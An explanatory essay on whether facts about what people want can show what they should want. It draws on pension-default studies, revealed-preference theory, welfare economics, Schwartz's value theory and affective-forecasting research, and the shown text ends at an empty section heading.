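# Descriptive and Prescriptive Sciences of Value: What People Want and What They Should Want

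## What people want, what they would want, and what they should want

Several sciences study what people want. Economists study preferences, which are a person's rankings of options, such as a larger pension above a newer car. They usually infer preferences from what the person chooses. Psychologists study values, by which they mean a person's general beliefs about what is desirable, such as security or independence, and they usually learn about these by asking. Both kinds of research are descriptive, so they can be accurate about what people want without establishing whether it is worth wanting. Researchers may correctly find that someone prefers cigarettes to health, for example, but whether cigarettes are worth preferring is a separate question that mostly philosophers have studied.

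A prescriptive science of value would try to use evidence to answer the separate question of what people should want. Whether such a science is possible depends on how facts about what people want connect with conclusions about what they should want, which is easiest to examine in a small case.

### A worker and her pension

Suppose a worker's pension plan deducts nothing from her pay unless she fills in a form. She never does, so she saves nothing. Later she moves to a firm with the same pay and the same plan, except that it deducts 3% unless she fills in a form. She doesn't fill in that form either, so she saves 3%. At both firms, when a colleague asks, she says she ought to be saving 8%. The two jobs differ only in the default, which is the arrangement that takes effect when a person does nothing.

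The worker is invented, but her behaviour is common. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe four American firms that changed whether employees were enrolled in the plan by default. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up themselves, compared with 86% to 96% when the firm enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

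Real employees have said things similar to her remark about 8%. For *Defined Contribution Pensions*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) surveyed employees of a large food company and matched 195 usable answers to the company's pension records. On average, the employees thought the ideal saving rate was 13.9% of income. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little, and 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions within a few months. Four months later, 3 of the 24 had done so.

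It would be easy to make too much of the default. In figures that NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces (NBER is the US National Bureau of Economic Research), about 25% of workers hired before a 3% automatic enrolment were in the plan after one month, but about 80% were in it by the twentieth. People catch up. They also change jobs and take the money out. When Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, allowed for all this, they found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. The worker in the story is more passive than most real ones, then, and her case is no measure of how strong defaults are. Its use is that it pulls apart four questions that usually travel together:

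1. What does she choose?
2. What does she say she wants?
3. What would she want if she were well informed and thinking clearly?
4. What should she want?

She chose nothing on one form and 3% on the other. An economist who treats each choice as revealing a preference must either explain why her ranking changed when only the form did, or concede that at least one choice revealed something other than a ranking. She may have kept the default out of inertia, or she may have taken it for advice.

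She says 8%, but it is hard to know what she means by it. She may be saying what she intends to do, or repeating something she read. She may also be expressing what philosophers call a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking, and the worker may likewise wish she cared more about being seventy. In their 2001 survey, Choi and colleagues said it was not clear what people meant by saving "too little", and 27% of those who said it were already putting 9% to 12% of their pay into the plan. Still, the remark is evidence of something, since the self-described undersavers did save less than those who thought their rate about right, 5.8% of income against 9.0%.

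Nobody in the story has found out what she would want if she were well informed and clear-headed. To find out, someone would have to go through her likely pension at each rate, her debts, her health and her plans with her, on a day when she was not tired or rushed. She might settle on 8% or 12%, or, if she has high-interest debt, on nothing until she has paid it off.

### Where the facts stop

A descriptive claim is about what people want, choose or approve, or what they would want, choose or approve under given conditions. A prescriptive claim is about what people should want or choose. Many writers say "normative" instead of "prescriptive", and this report uses the two words interchangeably except where a source distinguishes them.

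A claim's grammar is a poor guide to whether it is descriptive or prescriptive. When the worker says "I ought to save 8%", she is making a prescriptive claim, but "She says that she ought to save 8%" is descriptive and would be true even if 8% were a foolish figure. A survey finding that nine out of ten people say everyone ought to save more is also descriptive, because it reports what those people say.

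The claim about what the worker would want if she were informed and clear-headed is descriptive, but it is the easiest to misclassify because "informed and clear-headed" sounds like praise. It states a hypothetical fact, just as it is a fact that a glass on a shelf would break if it fell, even if it never falls. Similarly, there may be a truth about what the worker would choose after a long afternoon with the figures, and a psychologist could gather evidence for it by giving similar people such an afternoon. (There may also be no single truth, if her choice depends on the order in which she saw the figures.) The psychologist would learn what she would prefer under certain conditions, but whether she *should* prefer it is a separate question.

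Picking the conditions requires judgement. Beshears and colleagues give extra weight to the choices of people with education or training in the matter at hand, but they add that some "education" is little more than marketing or brainwashing. Anyone who decides which lessons inform a person and which manipulate her is already taking a view on how people should form their wants. Once the conditions are fixed, though, what she would want under them is a matter of fact.

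To get from the fact to a conclusion about what she should want takes an argument with an extra step:

- If she were informed and clear-headed, the worker would prefer to save 8%.
- People should want what they would want if they were informed and clear-headed.
- So the worker should want to save 8%.

The middle line is a bridge premise, the evaluative assumption that links facts about what someone wants to a conclusion about what they should want. It may well be true, and philosophers have long defended it in theories of idealised preference, meaning what a person would prefer under specified better conditions. But no survey of the worker or anyone else could establish it by itself. The reason is usually traced to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who noticed that writers moved from "is" to "ought" without explanation.

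Other bridge premises lead to different recommendations from the same facts about the woman. If people should get what they choose, she should save nothing at the first firm and 3% at the second, which is awkward because advice about her retirement then depends on which firm she works for. If people should get what they say they want, she should save 8% at both.

Economists sometimes state their bridge premise explicitly. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which an economist infers from choices, from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. In one method they describe for getting from the first to the second, the economist fits a model of behaviour, including people's mistakes and impulses, to data and then applies "normative axioms" that convert the estimates into an account of the person's interests. One possible axiom is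 that a benefit later in life counts as much as the same benefit now, apart from the chance of dying first.

That axiom makes a large difference to advice about saving. Households' saving behaviour implies that they discount future benefits by around 5% a year, so that a benefit 25 years away counts for about 30% of what it would count for today. The yearly risk of death for a 40-year-old American was about 0.22% in 1996. Discounting for that risk alone, and ignoring its rise with age, leaves the same benefit at about 95%. An adviser who used the first figure would tell a 40-year-old to save far less than one who used the second. More data could improve the estimate of how heavily people discount their old age, but the axiom about how heavily they should discount it needs a defence on other grounds.

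### "If you want that, do this"

Much useful advice seems to need no bridge premise. "If you want to retire at 65 on two-thirds of your pay, save 8%" is conditional advice. It takes the end as given and recommends a means, which an economist can check against wages, returns and life expectancy. "You should want a comfortable old age more than you want holidays now" is advice about the end itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), most economists think their science mainly helps policy makers choose means and has no bearing on the choice of ends. The entry also gives reasons to doubt that the division is so clean. One is that ends tend to be only partly specified. A worker who wants "enough to live on" has not said how much is enough, so whoever calculates her savings will have to choose a figure.

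Even when the end is definite, conditional advice does not become a plain "you ought" just because the person wants that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* uses the case of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. If people ought to keep their intentions and beliefs coherent, the ruler ought to do one of three things: give up the intention to stay in power, revise the belief that murder is necessary, or intend the murder. Coherence does not favour any of the three, so it does not follow that the ruler ought to kill the rival. The worker is in the same position with lower stakes. If two-thirds of her pay at 65 requires saving 8%, she can save the 8%, recheck the sums, or decide that half her pay at 68 would do.

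Philosophers disagree about what determines a person's reasons for action. On a desire-based theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains it, a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest basic desires, taken together. On a value-based theory, her reasons depend on which ends are worth pursuing, whatever she desires. If a madman's strongest basic desire is to start a nuclear war and he knows which button will do it, a desire-based theorist must say that he ought to press it, while a value-based theorist can deny this. Like its rival, the desire-based theory does more than report facts about desire, because it relies on the disputed bridge premise that you ought to do what would best satisfy your desires.

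### Good for her, or right

"Should" can also refer either to what is morally good or to what is good for the person. Suppose the worker saves nothing because she sends the money to a charity that treats sick children. This may be morally admirable, but it may also leave her poor and anxious in old age. How well a person's life goes for her is usually called her well-being or welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value using the example of a charitable gift, which may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, while it remains an open question whether giving it is good for the giver. Some philosophers hold that it always is, but that is a substantive view about what makes a life go well and doesn't follow from the meanings of the words.

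The charity case also shows that an informed and clear-headed preference need not concern one's own welfare. The worker might go through every figure, see exactly what her old age would be like, and still prefer to send the money. So a theorist who equates what is good for her with what she would prefer on reflection has to say whether that preference counts.

From here on, "what people should want" mainly means what is good for them. The report uses the word "moral" when it discusses what people owe to others.

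### The idea of a prescriptive science

A prescriptive science of value would go beyond conditional advice. Its practitioners would claim to find out which ends are worth having, to support their answers with evidence others could check, and to correct their mistakes. They could tell the worker that the security she would get from 8% is worth what she would give up for it, and explain how they knew.

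Max Weber, in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), recalled that economics began as a practical art, like clinical medicine, often with the sole purpose of judging the state's economic measures, and that some of his predecessors had hoped to make it an "ethical science" on empirical foundations. That ambition still has defenders of a sort. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Economists can tell you what you should want* (2016), the economists Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz object that economists who measure success by people's preferences have nothing useful to offer where people's values are themselves the problem. The article's example, financial scandals among bankers, is a moral case as much as a personal one.

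Weber thought the hope was confused. "An empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", he wrote. He thought scientists could still judge whether a person's means suit her end, work out what else she values that she will have to give up for it, and test whether her ideals are consistent. He considered the validity of her ultimate standards a matter of faith. The associated doctrine is value neutrality, the claim that a science can do its work without assuming what people ought to value. Hammersley (2017) reports that social scientists now widely reject Weber's version of it. He thinks they have mostly misunderstood it, and that advocates of a normative sociology face basic problems that they have not solved and seldom discuss.

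Some doubters worry about who would have the power to announce the results, and others worry about the evidence. If an economist tells the worker that 8% will buy a certain pension, she can wait and see whether it does. It is much less clear what observation could show that a secure old age is worth less than the holidays she gave up for it.

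## What economics measures, and where it begins to prescribe

Suppose the worker who has not filled in her pension form gets a bonus. She can spend it on a holiday, a roof repair or an extra pension contribution. To learn her preferences, an economist offers her the options two at a time. She chooses the holiday over the repair, the repair over the pension contribution, and the holiday over the pension contribution.

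From these choices the economist can build a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number matching its place in the chooser's ranking. The function satisfies u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when she weakly prefers x to y, meaning that she prefers x or is indifferent. "Utility" here is only the name of the number, not a quantity of pleasure or usefulness.

### Building the numbers

One simple method is to score each option by the number of options, including itself, that she ranks no higher than it. The holiday gets 3, the repair 2 and the pension payment 1.

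The recipe works because her ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitive means that if she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, she weakly prefers x to z. By transitivity, any option she ranks no higher than the repair also ranks no higher than the holiday, so the holiday's count includes everything in the repair's count. The holiday's count is larger because it also includes the holiday itself, which the repair's count does not.

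If either condition fails, no set of numbers will do. Suppose she takes the pension payment over the holiday but chooses as before between the other pairs. Then u(holiday) would have to exceed u(repair), which would have to exceed u(pension), which would have to exceed u(holiday), and no number exceeds itself. Or suppose she simply cannot rank the holiday against the pension payment. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so whatever the economist writes down will credit her with a comparison she hasn't made. (When goods come in continuous amounts, such as litres of milk, the economist also needs a technical condition, usually that small changes in the goods do not make her ranking jump.)

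There is nothing special about 3, 2 and 1. Each column of numbers below represents her ranking equally well.

| Option | Count | Count squared | Arbitrary numbers in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| Roof repair | 2 | 4 | 99 |
| Pension payment | 1 | 1 | −50 |

If u represents a ranking, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, because f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). So the first column does not show that she wants the holiday three times as much as the pension payment. The sizes of the gaps are also meaningless, because the step from repair to holiday is as large as the step from pension to repair in the first column, larger in the second and far smaller in the third. Economists who study gambles and calculate average utilities can change only the zero point and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Their numbers reflect a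 person's attitude to risk, but they still come from her own ranking.

The numbers also don't measure whether the ranking is good. If her brother ranks the same options in reverse, his pension payment gets the 3. Someone who consistently ranked pain above comfort would have a valid utility function with pain at the top, and would "maximise utility" by seeking pain.

### One axiom, two uses

Economists use choice axioms, such as completeness and transitivity, in two ways. As hypotheses, the axioms predict behaviour. Transitivity, for example, predicts that a person who chooses the holiday over the repair and the repair over the pension payment will choose the holiday over the pension payment. As standards of rationality, the axioms imply that a person who chooses otherwise has made a mistake somewhere.

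Suppose the worker's choices violate transitivity. If transitivity is a hypothesis about her, her choices refute it, unless she changed her mind between them, and the economist should revise the theory. If it is a standard, she should revise her preferences. Evidence about how often people obey the axiom can therefore support or undermine the hypothesis, but it does not show whether they ought to obey it. Whether people accept the axiom once someone points out that they have broken it is a further empirical question.

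The best-known argument for transitivity as a standard is the money pump. Suppose the worker whose preferences run in a circle starts with the roof repair. She prefers the holiday to the repair, so she will pay a pound to swap. She will pay another pound to swap the holiday for the pension payment, and a third to swap that for the repair, which leaves her with what she had at the start and three pounds less.

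Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, objects that this argument depends on a view of what people's ends should be, because it assumes that one of them is not to lose money. He adds that not every axiom economists use can be defended by a similar argument. The assumption about money is evaluative, even though few people would reject it, and an economist who uses transitivity to make a client's ranking consistent relies on something like it.

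### How economists came to set ends aside

Economists did not always think that they should leave people's ends alone. In 1890 John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, divided the subject into a positive science of what is, a normative science of what ought to be, and an "art", roughly what economists now call applied economics. *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (Mongin, 2006) credits him with bringing the positive–normative division into the field. Keynes wanted the division to prevent mistakes. *Morality and Value Neutrality in Economics* (Li, 2016) quotes his remark that confusing the branches had been "the source of many mischievous errors". For instance, a finding about how competition sets wages can easily be mistaken for a finding that competition sets them fairly. Such mistakes are a reason to keep the branches separate, but not to give up the normative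 one.

Weber doubted that any science could validate a person's ultimate standards. He also distinguished between making a value judgement and studying one. A sociologist can work out what a trade unionist values, why he values it and what follows from it, without approving or disapproving of it.

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, brought Weber's view into English-speaking economics and made it stricter. He defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that could serve different ends, and concluded that economists should not judge the ends. In his example, a preacher converts a community of pleasure-seekers to a life of prayer. Rents for vineyards fall, and rents for quarries that supply church stone rise. Economists can explain both changes with the same theory, without judging whether the conversion was an improvement.

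Robbins also appealed to the gap between "is" and "ought". Economists can check a claim about the price of pork by asking people what they would pay or by watching them shop, but he could not conceive of a similar check on the claim that it is wrong to value pork. He had a political reason, too, for marking off the disputes that evidence could settle. People can often use evidence to resolve disagreements about means, but if they disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live.

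Robbins applied the same strictness to a popular argument for redistribution. Many economists held that an extra pound gives a poor person more satisfaction than a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that no observation could show this. Two economists who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can ask A or watch A choose, but he saw no test that would settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. The utility numbers can't settle it either, because the 3 for the worker's holiday and the 3 for her brother's pension payment are not amounts of the same thing.

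Paul Samuelson, in work he began publishing in 1938, was concerned more with evidence than with ends. Utility can't be observed, so he set out to rebuild the theory of the consumer on observable purchases alone. Suppose a loaf of bread and a bottle of milk each cost £1, and a shopper buys four loaves and two bottles for £6. She could have bought two loaves and four bottles for the same money, so her choice reveals a weak preference for the first basket. The next week milk costs £2, and she buys two loaves and four bottles for £10, although the first basket would have cost only £8. This reveals a strict preference for the second basket, so no single ranking fits her choices in both weeks.

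Economists still work like this. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) use data on prices and purchases to ask which ways of dividing goods could be efficient under some set of preferences consistent with the data. They note that the data usually leave many pairs of options unranked.

Some economists went on to define a preference as a pattern of choice. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes two of them, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for whom "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms. Hausman argues that this misdescribes what economists do, because preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. If the worker's colleague spends her bonus on her roof because she wrongly thinks the deadline for pension payments has passed, it would be a mistake to infer that she prefers the repair.

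Milton Friedman, in a 1953 essay, gave a more hopeful reason for concentrating on positive economics. He thought that most disagreements about economic policy, at least among disinterested citizens, came from different predictions rather than different basic values. People on both sides of the minimum wage debate want the poor to earn a decent living, he argued, but they disagree about whether the law will bring that about. If so, better predictions should produce agreement. Friedman's explanation is itself an empirical conjecture, and it may hold for only some policies.

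Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, ranks the essays by Robbins and Friedman as the century's two most important works on economic method, and reports that the value-free conception is still widely but not universally accepted. But of the five, only Robbins tried to show that economists, as economists, *cannot* judge ends. Mongin argues that neither of Robbins's main arguments supports a conclusion that strong.

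No "ought" follows from facts alone, but an economist can still include an "ought" among the premises. A theory can begin with "we should try to maintain full employment" and combine it with facts about wages and interest rates. Robbins needed to show that economists must leave such statements out, but this principle shows only that they may.

Neutrality about ends is also hard to maintain. One of Robbins's own examples is Robinson Crusoe, who wants a fence and good fires but has too little wood for both. Mongin points out that to say how Crusoe should divide the wood, an economist needs to know how Crusoe ranks combinations of the two, such as whether he would accept a slightly smaller fence for a slightly bigger fire. Taking the ends as given does not supply this ranking, and an economist who fills it in will use principles such as transitivity.

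### From "preferred" to "better"

In the standard picture that *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (Hausman, 2012) describes, economists use a person's ranking of her options in two ways. They hypothesise that she chooses the highest-ranked option she can afford. They also claim that the higher this option ranks, the better off she is, but her choices do not establish this claim about welfare.

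Ostapiuk (2020), in *The Eclipse of Value-Free Economics*, thinks that many economists treat "what people choose is best for them" as a neutral assumption, because people would otherwise have chosen something else. He considers it a normative claim, which seems right, because it is about what is good for people and rules out their choosing badly.

Governments rely on the step whenever they use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money. Suppose a council is considering a bypass. Each of 1,000 residents would pay up to £30 to have it, and each of 50 people along the new route would accept it for £400. The gains come to £30,000 and the losses to £20,000, so the analyst recommends building. Spelled out, the argument runs:

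1. The 1,000 residents prefer having the bypass, at any price below £30, to not having it. The 50 prefer not having it, unless they get at least £400.
2. If a person prefers one outcome to another, it is better for that person.
3. If the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, the change makes people better off on balance.
4. The council should do what makes people better off on balance.
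5. So the council should build the bypass.

Premise 3 is controversial because nobody has to pay the compensation, and because rich people can offer more than poor people for the same benefit. The council could avoid relying on it by charging each of the 1,000 residents £25 and giving each of the 50 losers £500. Everyone would then prefer the bypass to no bypass. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the old arrangement.

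So far this is only a fact about rankings. As Robbins said of markets in which supply meets demand, "Equilibrium is just equilibrium". To get a recommendation, the council still needs premise 2 and the milder principle that it should make changes that are better for some people and worse for nobody. According to Mongin, the economists who developed this approach in the 1930s and 1940s defined the Pareto comparison in terms of people's preferences, then knowingly added a separate value judgement that connected it with the social good.

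Premise 2 is a powerful bridge premise. If it were true, nobody could want the wrong thing for herself, and what the worker should want for her own good would simply be whatever she wants now.

It fails when people have false beliefs. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, uses the case of someone who does not realise that her drink contains arsenic. She prefers drinking it to leaving it, and drinking it kills her. A defender might say that she really prefers a refreshing drink, which this isn't. But then her reaching for the glass no longer reveals her preference between drinking *this* and leaving it, which puts premise 1 in doubt instead. The same problem arises if residents will pay for the bypass only because they mistakenly believe it will cure their children's asthma, since the bypass they want is not the one the council can build.

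Preferences about other people's lives cause a different problem, which better information does not solve. The worker who sent her savings to charity got what she preferred and may still have been worse off. In another of Hersch's examples, a mildly hungry person knowingly goes without so that a starving stranger can have her sandwich, and she too may be worse off. Suppose a woman who lives far away would pay £50 towards the bypass because she pities the villagers. It goes ahead and she never hears of it. The analyst counts £50 as a benefit *to her*, although nothing in her life has changed. The analyst could try to count only what people want for themselves, but cannot tell from an offer of £50 why someone would pay it.

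One could also defend the recommendation without appealing to welfare, by arguing that a democratic government should do what people want because they want it, whether or not it is good for them. That view is respectable, but it is a different bridge premise, and it would not justify the council in saying that the bypass makes anyone better off.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept both objections and still defend the economists' practice. They argue that preferences are evidence of welfare, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, and deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The evidence is good when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Hersch's three conditions are that the person has true beliefs about the options, is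 competent to evaluate what is good for her, and is choosing for her own benefit. The arsenic drinker has false beliefs and the sandwich giver is choosing for someone else's benefit, so neither case counts against the view.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* holds that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, but only when the preferences are informed. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman instead treats preferences as evidence of welfare and concludes that where they are poor evidence, there is little reason to satisfy them, which limits what economists can recommend. A shopper's preference between familiar kinds of bread is probably good evidence of what benefits her, but her preference between pensions, which she may choose only once or twice in her life, may well not be.

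To tell whether the conditions hold, an economist has to know whether someone is a good judge of her own good, and that requires knowing something about what is good for her. According to Hersch, Hausman holds that platitudes are enough for this. Nobody needs a philosophical theory to know that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. But when a platitude already shows what is good for someone, the economist hardly needs to look at her choices. Choices matter in the unclear cases, where the economist has to assume that people judge as well as they do in the clear ones.

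Hersch's main objection is that the platitudes support other measures just as well. Surveys of life satisfaction and figures on life expectancy are also evidence of how well people's lives are going. If residents would pay for the bypass but people in similar villages were no more satisfied after getting one, the council cannot use the evidential view to decide which measure to believe. This does not defeat the view, since doctors also work with signs that conflict. But doctors can often find out later which sign was misleading, by a biopsy for example. It is harder to say what would show which measure of welfare was misleading.

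The evidential view replaces premise 2 with a weaker and more plausible one, that under certain conditions what people prefer is usually better for them. Data on choices alone still can't establish this premise. But if preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, they can be wrong, so whether people prefer what is good for them is no longer a trivial question, as it was under premise 2.

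### How far the value judgements reach

Mongin distinguishes four positions on value judgements in economics. Strong neutrality, Robbins's view, is that economists should make none in their professional work. Weak neutrality allows some, such as one needed to give advice, provided that they are few, easy to identify and separable from the factual claims. Samuelson and the other economists who added a value judgement to the Pareto comparison held this view. Strong non-neutrality, which Mongin attributes to the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, is the view that value judgements run through the whole of social science and no one can separate them from the facts. Mongin himself defends weak non-neutrality, the view that economists make many value judgements, often with good reason, and that some are hard to spot or impossible to separate from factual claims, although plenty of economics contains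 none.

He points out, against Myrdal, that some terms in economics are plainly factual, such as tons of cement or numbers of supermarkets. To study French income inequality, a researcher has to find it interesting, but she doesn't have to think it good or bad.

Mongin's case against weak neutrality rests largely on words that describe and evaluate at once. Suppose one economist says that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care are not poor, and another says that they are if they can afford nothing more. The two may agree on every figure about these people's lives and still disagree about whether they are poor, because they disagree about how bad it is to live like that. An economist could define poverty as living on less than $5 a day, and the number of people below that line would be a matter of fact. But others could object that the definition leaves out people who are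 poor, which would restart the dispute. So stipulation probably separates fact from value more often than Mongin allows, but it does so by moving the value judgement into the choice of definition.

Mongin finds a similar difficulty in Weber's trade unionist. A real trade unionist's values may conflict or leave gaps, but a sociologist who wants to describe a typical one needs a consistent and fairly complete set. When values conflict, the sociologist has to drop some of them, and logic doesn't determine which. Mongin suspects that scholars will tend to keep the values they share. An economist who completes a client's ranking faces the same temptation.

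Mongin takes an example from Friedman's own career. In 1968 Friedman recommended that central banks increase the money supply by a fixed percentage each year. Some of the discussion was about means, such as whether to announce the target, but most was about whether the target was worth having, which required weighing the lasting damage of inflation against a temporary rise in employment. Many people objected to the rule, but according to Mongin nobody complained that economists should not judge the ends of policy.

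## What psychology measures when it studies values

One person prefers lemon jelly beans to orange ones, and a devout Muslim will not eat pork. An economist can represent both with a utility function, but the function won't show that one is a taste and the other a sacred rule. *The heterogeneity of human value types* uses a similar pair of cases to show how much utility theory leaves out, and lists 30 subfields of psychology that study different kinds of values.

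Psychologists who ask what people want or value may be measuring how strongly something attracts a person, how much she enjoys it, how much she expects to enjoy it, what she says when asked to choose, or what she believes matters in life. These measures can conflict for the same person.

### Schwartz's ten values

The leading theory of values comes from the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Licht (2009), who wants to build Schwartz's theory into economics, describes values in *Expanded Rationality* as "conceptions of the desirable", as opposed to the merely preferred. For example, wanting a particular holiday in July is a preference, while thinking that pleasure matters in life is a value.

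Schwartz derived ten basic values from what people need as biological organisms, what they need in order to coordinate with each other, and what groups need to survive. Conformity is on the list, for example, because groups would fall apart if their members acted on every impulse that hurt someone. The last column of the table gives the values' average order of importance in samples from 13 countries, as reported in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001).

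| Value | What a person who holds it aims at | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Safety and stability, for herself and society | 4 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | 5 |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of her culture or religion | 9 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to her | 1 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | 2= |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | 2= |
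| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 10 |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so power at the bottom is next to security at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and a person can often pursue them together. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because acting on one gets in the way of the other. For example, someone who always seeks novelty will find it hard to keep old customs. Schwartz summarises the circle as two conflicts, one between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.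 Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

If the circle is right, a behaviour that correlates most positively with one value should have steadily lower correlations with the others in both directions round the circle. Schwartz reports a test with 2,849 voters from the Rome region in Italy's 2001 election. Voting for the centre-right correlated most positively with security (0.20) and most negatively with universalism (−0.28), and the other values came between them in nearly the predicted order. These correlations are modest, and the strongest accounts for about 8% of the variation in votes. But age, income and education each had a correlation with voting below 0.08.

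### How the questionnaires work

The older of Schwartz's two main questionnaires lists 56 or 57 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The scale is lopsided because people regard most values as at least mildly important. A person's score for universalism is her average rating of the universalism items. Researchers then adjust the scores because some people give high ratings to everything.

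The other questionnaire suits children aged about 11 and older, and people whose schooling did not train them in abstract questions. Respondents read descriptions of 40 people, each a sentence or two long, such as a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things. For each one they answer the question "How much like you is this person?" The questionnaire does not identify values as its topic.

People may claim values that they don't act on. To check this, Schwartz had 90 students in Israel divide money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. The cooperative option meant giving up a little so that the other person got the most possible. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. So the ratings give some indication of how people act, at least when the stakes are small.

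### What people around the world rate highest

Schwartz and Bardi compared 13 representative or nearly representative national samples with samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets. The mean correlation between each of the 13 countries' ratings and the average of the others was 0.92.

The main exception was in Africa, where Black teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Their ratings closely matched those of other African samples, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the difference. In a few samples, however, respondents did not clearly distinguish all ten values.

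Schwartz and Bardi call the worldwide average a "normative baseline". Here "normative" means typical, as when a doctor compares a child's height with the norm for the child's age. Ghanaian students who rank conformity highest differ from the average, but the data give no reason to think they are mistaken.

The word "desirable" can cause the same confusion. A finding that everyone on earth believes security is desirable would be descriptive, like a survey of how much people think they ought to save. Their agreement might still be evidence that the belief is true, if they had reached it independently and by a reliable method. But Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that people agree because societies teach the values that help groups function. On this account, concern for outsiders (part of universalism) ranks below concern for one's own circle (benevolence) because groups depend less on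 concern for outsiders, and it may even weaken them in a conflict. If so, people would rank benevolence above universalism whether or not strangers deserve equal concern.

The circle explains why the worker with the bonus is torn between the holiday and the pension, but it doesn't determine which she should choose.

### Wanting without liking

What people want can also differ from what they enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Peciña, Berridge and colleagues (2003) compared ordinary mice with mutants that had about 70% more dopamine between their brain cells. The mutants ate and drank more. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner, learned in fewer trials and paused less often. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the mutants showed no more of the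 facial expressions that indicate pleasure in rodents than ordinary mice did, so they seemed to want the sugar more without liking it more.

Later studies in people partly support this separation. Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks the brain's opioids, or a placebo. Both drugs reduced the effort people made for food and gentle touch, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when they got a reward they liked. But Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that raising dopamine in 27 people increased their pleasure in music and blocking it reduced that pleasure, so the separation may not hold for every kind of enjoyment.

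Wanting something without liking it is not necessarily a mistake. It plausibly is one for an addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys. But a mountaineer may want to reach a summit and enjoy almost none of the climb, and many people would say that she has nothing to correct. Calling her mistaken requires the premise that only pleasure is worth wanting, which measurements of dopamine cannot establish.

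### Wrong guesses about future feelings

People often choose things because they expect them to bring happiness. Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting tenure, a permanent post, or being refused it. On a seven-point scale they predicted about 5.9 and 3.4. Former assistant professors who had learned their result within the previous five years rated their actual happiness at about 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they had not. The forecasters expected a gap of 2.5 points, but the real one was about half a point. (The study compared different people, so some of the discrepancy could reflect differences between the groups.)

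Psychologists disagree about how large such errors are. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that much of the error comes from how the question is worded. When asked how they will feel in general after an event, people tend to answer how they will feel *about the event*, and their forecasts of that were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people overestimate how strongly they will feel even when the question is clear.

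Suppose the original finding is right, and an assistant professor learns that being refused tenure would hurt less than she fears. If she wants tenure only to be happy, she has reason to work fewer weekends. If she wants it so that she can finish a history of the Ottoman navy, the finding gives her little reason to change her plans. And if people recover by losing interest in research, she may not regard their later contentment as good news. The study shows that her forecast is probably wrong, but it doesn't show how much her future feelings should count, or whether to measure them moment by moment or by overall satisfaction with life.

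### Preferences made up on the spot

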